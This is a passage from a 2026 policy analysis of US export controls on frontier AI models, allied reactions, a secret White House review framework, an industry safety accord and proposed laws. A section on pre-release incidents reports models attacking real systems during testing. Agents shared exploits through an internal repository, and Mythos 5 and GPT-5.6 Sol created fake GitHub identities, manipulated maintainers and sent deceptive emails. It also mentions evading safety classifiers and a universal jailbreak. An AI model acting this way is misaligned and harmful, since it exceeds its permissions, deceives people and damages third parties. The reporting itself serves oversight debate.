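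Patches for commercial software couldn't protect every organisation. Organisations write some of their own software and connect bought programs in ways the makers never tested. Some can't patch quickly, a problem the Five Eyes agencies raised about operational systems, such as those that run industrial plants. Suppose a water company in Canada updates its pump controllers once a year. An American partner finds a flaw in the controllers in July and the manufacturer issues a patch in August, but the company won't install it until spring. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the manufacturer changed, which is much easier with a model. The company would do better if it could examine its own network with a strong model in July and disconnect whatever it can't fix.

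The Five Eyes agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that "defenders must do the same." Garbarino drew the same lesson from the warning. Although he has taken the threat from China very seriously, he wanted federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators to be able to use advanced American models to find flaws before adversaries did.

Attackers lost less from the order because Fable 5 was already hard for them to misuse and they had alternatives. Criminals who used it had to get past its classifiers, on accounts that Anthropic could monitor and close. They could instead use an open-weight model, which is weaker but which no company monitors. Anthropic's comparison tests suggested that such a model would have been enough for the flaws in Amazon's report. A skilled foreign agency would have lost a great deal if it had found a way to remove Fable 5's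 safeguards completely. Officials may have feared this, but they have published no evidence that any agency had done it.

These points are an argument against withholding a model from vetted defenders, but not against withholding it from the public for a while. The case for withholding it from defenders rests on the suspicion that some of them would pass it on.

### How allies reacted

Allied governments found out in June that they could lose the best American models overnight. Social Cyber, in a commentary for business leaders, pointed out that Washington had imposed the controls without consulting allies. Britain objected directly, and City AM reported in a headline that Trump was set to reject a British plea over the ban. The headline appeared on the same page as City AM's report on the Five Eyes warning, *'Act now': AI models capable of attacks on governments months away* (Grice, 2026).

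On 22 June the heads of the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies joined the NSA in urging companies to use AI to defend themselves. But at the time, Anthropic needed a US licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any company in those four countries. The requirement also appeared to cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards. The agencies' joint statement doesn't mention the requirement, perhaps because two American agencies also signed it.

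British think tanks were blunter. Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile and thought it undermined global safety and governance at a pivotal time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence and security institute RUSI, described Washington as making an example of Anthropic to show what the government can do. It presented the episode as part of a wider pattern of restricting new models in the name of security, which AI companies themselves had begun with releases such as Mythos Preview.

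Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security sharpened the complaint. According to Insurance Journal, it told US agencies to use several AI suppliers and to seek assurances that nobody would interrupt their access. Allies wanted much the same assurance, but the United States was interrupting their access.

The McMahon Act, which Congress passed in 1946, is a close parallel from nuclear history. It ended US nuclear cooperation with all other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the United States resumed cooperation with Britain in 1958. Cutting off an ally had not kept the technology from spreading, and both countries had lost years of joint work.

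Some European lawmakers similarly argued that the EU should secure its own AI. That would be expensive and slow. A European company that needs a model next month can't wait for it and would be tempted to use a downloadable Chinese model, which nobody can switch off remotely. If enough companies chose one, an order meant to protect America's lead would help its main competitor.

The allies agree with Washington about the danger. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of potentially catastrophic consequences if AI develops without control, according to Enikos. But the June order cast doubt on whether the United States would treat its allies as partners in managing that danger.

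### Whether a consumer product can be handled like a weapon

The Spectator Australia (2026) argued three days after the order that Washington had effectively put frontier models in the same regulatory category as weapons. Legally, the models were in a different category, because Commerce used its rules for dual-use civilian technology. The State Department controls weapons exports under separate rules, and nuclear technology has its own laws.

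In practice, the objection concerns who the users are. Governments guard nuclear weapons and let nobody buy them, so the law doesn't have to separate good customers from bad ones. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom wanted help with tasks such as emails, homework and code. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thought it would be "nearly impossible" to quickly enforce a distinction by nationality for such a widely distributed product.

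Ratcliffe's own speech shows that the comparison to a weapon fits poorly. He told an audience of technology companies that the CIA wanted to buy their products faster and with less red tape. At the same conference, Amazon announced $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies, Thanh Hà reported. The government depends on a commercial industry that funds its research by selling to the public. If the government treated every frontier model as a weapon, the companies would have much less money to build new ones.

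Nuclear power may be a better comparison. It is dangerous and useful, private companies sell it, and governments inspect a reactor before it starts. According to TechDefused, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that if AI companies believe their own warnings that their systems might cause human extinction, governments should license those systems before release, as they license reactors and commercial aircraft. Such a licence would apply to the product and its safeguards, so the seller wouldn't have to know anyone's nationality.

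The reactor comparison has a weakness that favours the officials, though. Fuel for an ordinary power station is enriched to only a few per cent and can't explode like a bomb, whatever a saboteur does to the controls, but Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's hacking ability behind its safeguards. A regulator would have to judge how well those safeguards hold up under attack, and keep judging as attackers find new methods. That is harder than inspecting a reactor, but testers can at least do it before millions of people rely on the model.

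## The review process for models released after July 2026

The executive order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to produce classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for showing powerful models to the government. On 3 August a White House official said the review framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The tests and the threshold are classified, so outsiders can't check whether they were ready too.

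The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covers. Almost everything outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended a briefing or spoke to someone who had.

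### The briefing on 4 August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft in July or earlier. On 4 August, officials showed companies the final version at a staff-level White House meeting, which Meta and Nvidia also attended. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

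The order classifies the tests but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified documents to everyone. That is a weak reason, since a description of the procedure wouldn't help a developer cheat on the tests. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials also told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. This suggests that the officials weren't worried about people knowing it existed.

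According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The agreement is a weaker commitment than it seems, because the order lets developers choose whether to submit a model. Still, it suggests that none of the largest American developers wanted to be seen refusing.

Some companies that weren't at the meeting might stay out of the arrangement because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to, Semafor reported. Smaller developers told Nolan they were worried that customers would come to prefer models with the government's approval, and that only the large companies would know how to get it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome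 than anything the Biden administration had done.

### How a review runs

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the procedure, and Nolan's source confirmed parts of it. The table combines both accounts with Axios' later reporting.

| Part of the review | What people briefed on it described | What they couldn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
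| Timing | Up to 30 days before release, with a model as close to its final form as possible | How a developer should first approach the government |
| Testers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which offices, and who in them can use the model |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Early users | "Trusted partners" get the model before the public | Who chooses to apply, who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

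The reported definition of a covered model is broader than the one in the order. The order counts only hacking ability, while the "national security risks" in the reported definition could include help with biological weapons. This makes sense because a model that could help someone start an epidemic deserves testing as much as one that can break into a bank. But the reported definition is also much vaguer. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

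That is probably workable for OpenAI and Anthropic, because nearly all their top models would qualify. It is much less useful to a company slightly behind them. A developer might train a model that is about as good as the best models of six months ago but unusually good at finding software flaws. That model isn't state of the art overall, but it may be dangerous. The order allows the developer to ask the government about it, but the developer would have to ask without knowing what the answer depends on.

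The limit on employees' access is the most puzzling part. Nolan took it to mean that a company's own staff might lose some or all access to their model while the government examined it. That would be a serious burden on AI companies, which use their new models to write code and do research well before customers get them. The limit would also be the only known part of the framework that affects internal use, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI ignored.

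The limit may instead apply to government employees. The order directed officials to set rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property for the period when the government has a developer's model. A company would ask for a locked-down system, with a record of everyone who opens it, before handing over a product worth billions of dollars. This reading fits the order better, though the leaked description supports either reading.

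No single agency runs the review. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to approve GPT-5.6, and the framework seems to make that standard practice. This lets specialists in different risks examine the same model, but a developer may receive several opinions with nobody to tell it which one takes precedence.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, may well do much of the testing. It has the most experience of this work, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a June White House directive as weakening CAISI, but the unit examined Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 within weeks of that directive.

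Nobody has described what happens if the testers object, either in the order or in the leaked accounts. If the NSA found a way around a model's safeguards on day 25 and the developer thought the problem was minor, officials could ask for a delay and the developer could refuse. The government would then have to accept the release or use export law, the same options it had with Fable 5. A review at least makes it more likely that the two sides will have this argument before customers depend on the model, and with some test results available.

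### Open models

The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly says that nothing in it restricts them after their release, according to Axios. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia had staff at the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met President Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before. Huang had an opportunity to argue for the exemption, but that doesn't show that he brought it about.

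The practical case for it is that the government can't take back a model people have already downloaded, and Chinese companies wouldn't submit theirs anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Another source said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about.

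This explains why the framework can't cover Chinese models, but not why it leaves out American open models *before* their release, when a review would do the most good. A closed model with a dangerous flaw can be patched or switched off, as Fable 5 was, but an open one can't be. Officials seem to have seen the problem. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that they told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Some developers of open models might welcome this, because they fear losing customers to closed models that have been reviewed.

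### Models that caused harm before their release

While officials were finishing the framework, several AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during testing. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI researchers traced it to early May, when AI agents were testing an unreleased model on security tasks and struggling to complete them. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal code repository. Over time they used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work, according to Nolan's summary of an account of the researchers' talk at the Black Hat security conference.

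Meta then disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. The model had reached the internet because Irregular, the outside lab testing it, had set up the test environment wrongly. Irregular said Anthropic had disclosed the same type of mistake a week earlier.

Two of the models that the US government had restricted in June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also took unauthorised actions during hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. The institute counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers,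 so ordinary customers wouldn't have seen the same behaviour. It said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, but its researchers didn't fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

A review just before launch may come too late to prevent incidents like these. In the Hugging Face case, the trouble started while OpenAI was still testing the model internally. A government tester who received the finished model weeks or months later could have learned about the danger but couldn't have prevented the attack. By asking for models as close to release as possible, officials get more accurate results about what the public will use but give up the chance to catch problems earlier.

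The incidents also strengthen the case for keeping models in secure storage during a review, because a government lab that tests hacking ability can make the same mistake as Irregular.

The framework also doesn't set up a way for companies to report such incidents publicly, Axios found. Congress hasn't passed a law on such reporting, and state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Reporting would have been one of the easier things to add, since companies were already disclosing some of these cases voluntarily. A common rule would at least define what counts as an incident and set a deadline for reporting it.

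### Later releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

By 9 September OpenAI had released Astra, an obvious candidate for review under the framework. Axios described it as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower in June, and officials had still asked for a limited preview and vetted its first customers. If the government was applying a consistent standard, Astra should have received at least as much scrutiny. Axios's report on the release did not say whether officials had tested the model first.

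On 28 September, OpenAI itself halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The halt shows that a model can be kept off the market for reasons other than government pressure. A developer knows its model long before any official does, and it may have commercial reasons to hold back one that doesn't reliably follow instructions. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

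Anthropic had less freedom than its rivals to skip a review. In June it had promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier, and Lutnick could restore the export controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 under that promise. The promise applied more clearly to Fable 5.2, which belongs to the line that Commerce had restricted. Anthropic could in principle have argued that Opus 5.5 didn't advance the frontier enough to count, but it would have risked Lutnick restoring the controls.

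Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement with the Commerce Department in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials could therefore examine Gemini 4 without relying on the August framework.

All three companies had testing arrangements, but on different terms. Anthropic's came with a threat, and Google's predated the dispute. A shared framework should have made the terms more equal, and perhaps it has. But as long as the framework's terms are secret, customers have to rely on what the companies and the government choose to disclose to know whether officials examined Gemini 4 as thoroughly as Fable 5.2.

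It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain didn't respond. Two months later, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the United States could lose early warnings about flaws in new models. The British institute, for example, had found the beginnings of a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before launch.

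### A general export rule

The review didn't replace export controls. Commerce can still send a company another letter like the one of 12 June, as the head of BIS reminded developers in July. A published rule covering every developer would be fairer, and lawyers suggested making one quickly through a temporary export category called 0Y521.

BIS created this category for items that aren't on its control list but that would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments to add an item, and announces each addition in the Federal Register. The classification lasts a year unless BIS extends it, which gives officials time to write a permanent rule.

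BIS has already used this category for one kind of AI. In January 2020 it added software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export that software anywhere except Canada. The rule was narrow and described a particular function, so a company could tell from the text whether its product was covered.

A similar rule for frontier models would fix two faults of the June letter, because it would apply to all developers and require other departments' agreement. But it wouldn't settle whether a foreigner who sends a question to an American server receives an export. BIS's published opinions suggest not, so the rule would have a firm legal basis only for copies of the weights. To cover ordinary users, Commerce would need the Remote Access Security Act or a convincing reason to abandon those opinions.

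The rule would also be hard to draft. If it set a threshold for hacking ability, officials would have to publish at least some of what the executive order lets them keep classified. They would lose some influence over developers too, because a company that knows exactly what the law forbids has less reason to accommodate officials on other matters.

### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon, whose researchers had found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft.

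Officials test models under the August framework, while companies check themselves under the accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Earlier the same day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, although his Commerce Department had kept two of the most advanced AI products off the market three months before.

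Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. Londono (2026) was more positive in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He saw the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left important questions open.

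The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

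Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but it could also mean that each company writes its own and then pays an auditor to confirm that it meets them. The accord doesn't yet have safeguards like those in financial auditing. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they apply accounting rules that their clients didn't write, and investors can sue over false accounts.

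The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, may produce something firmer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them. The last two areas go well beyond the June order, which was about hacking ability.

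### Proposals for a law

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Several people want Congress to do more than that.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that frontier developers be required to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would have developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

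The power over training is the biggest difference from the current review. Officials now see a model when it is nearly finished, but the Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do damage months earlier. Evaluators inside a laboratory might notice agents swapping exploits on a message board as it happened. They would also see a company's most valuable secrets, so Amodei is asking a lot of his competitors.

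David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had fought over the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance because only the biggest can afford to comply. The worry is reasonable, as Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers far more easily than a new company can. But Amodei's rules are for frontier developers, which are already large. The same objection also applies to the existing framework, since a few big companies commented on the draft, officials briefed a small group on the result, and everyone else had to guess what it said. Smaller developers would know more about the rules under a published law.

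Critics on the left want a law mainly to restrain the president. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the June restrictions and the secret framework amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. He warns that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. He offers this as a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried it. It does show a weakness in the system, because the list of trusted partners is unpublished and outsiders could not tell if this happened.

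Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. He would attach conditions to that power: the government must disclose what it has done, the developer can go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. Under these conditions, Commerce could still have acted on a Friday evening in June, but it would have had to explain itself afterwards, and Anthropic could have challenged the explanation without first having to argue about what counts as an export.

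Two bills from the summer, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address parts of this. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led federal system. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA, which decides which models the June order covers, is part of the Defense Department and works mostly in secret. But it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency does, so a civilian regulator would probably still need its help with the tests.

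Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also wants developers to be legally liable for harm their models cause. Unlike in a review, officials wouldn't have to predict which models are dangerous, but someone would have to be hurt first and then show that the model caused the harm.

Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes the hearings Conner had urged on the June restrictions much more likely. Democrats would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto, to turn any of these proposals into law.
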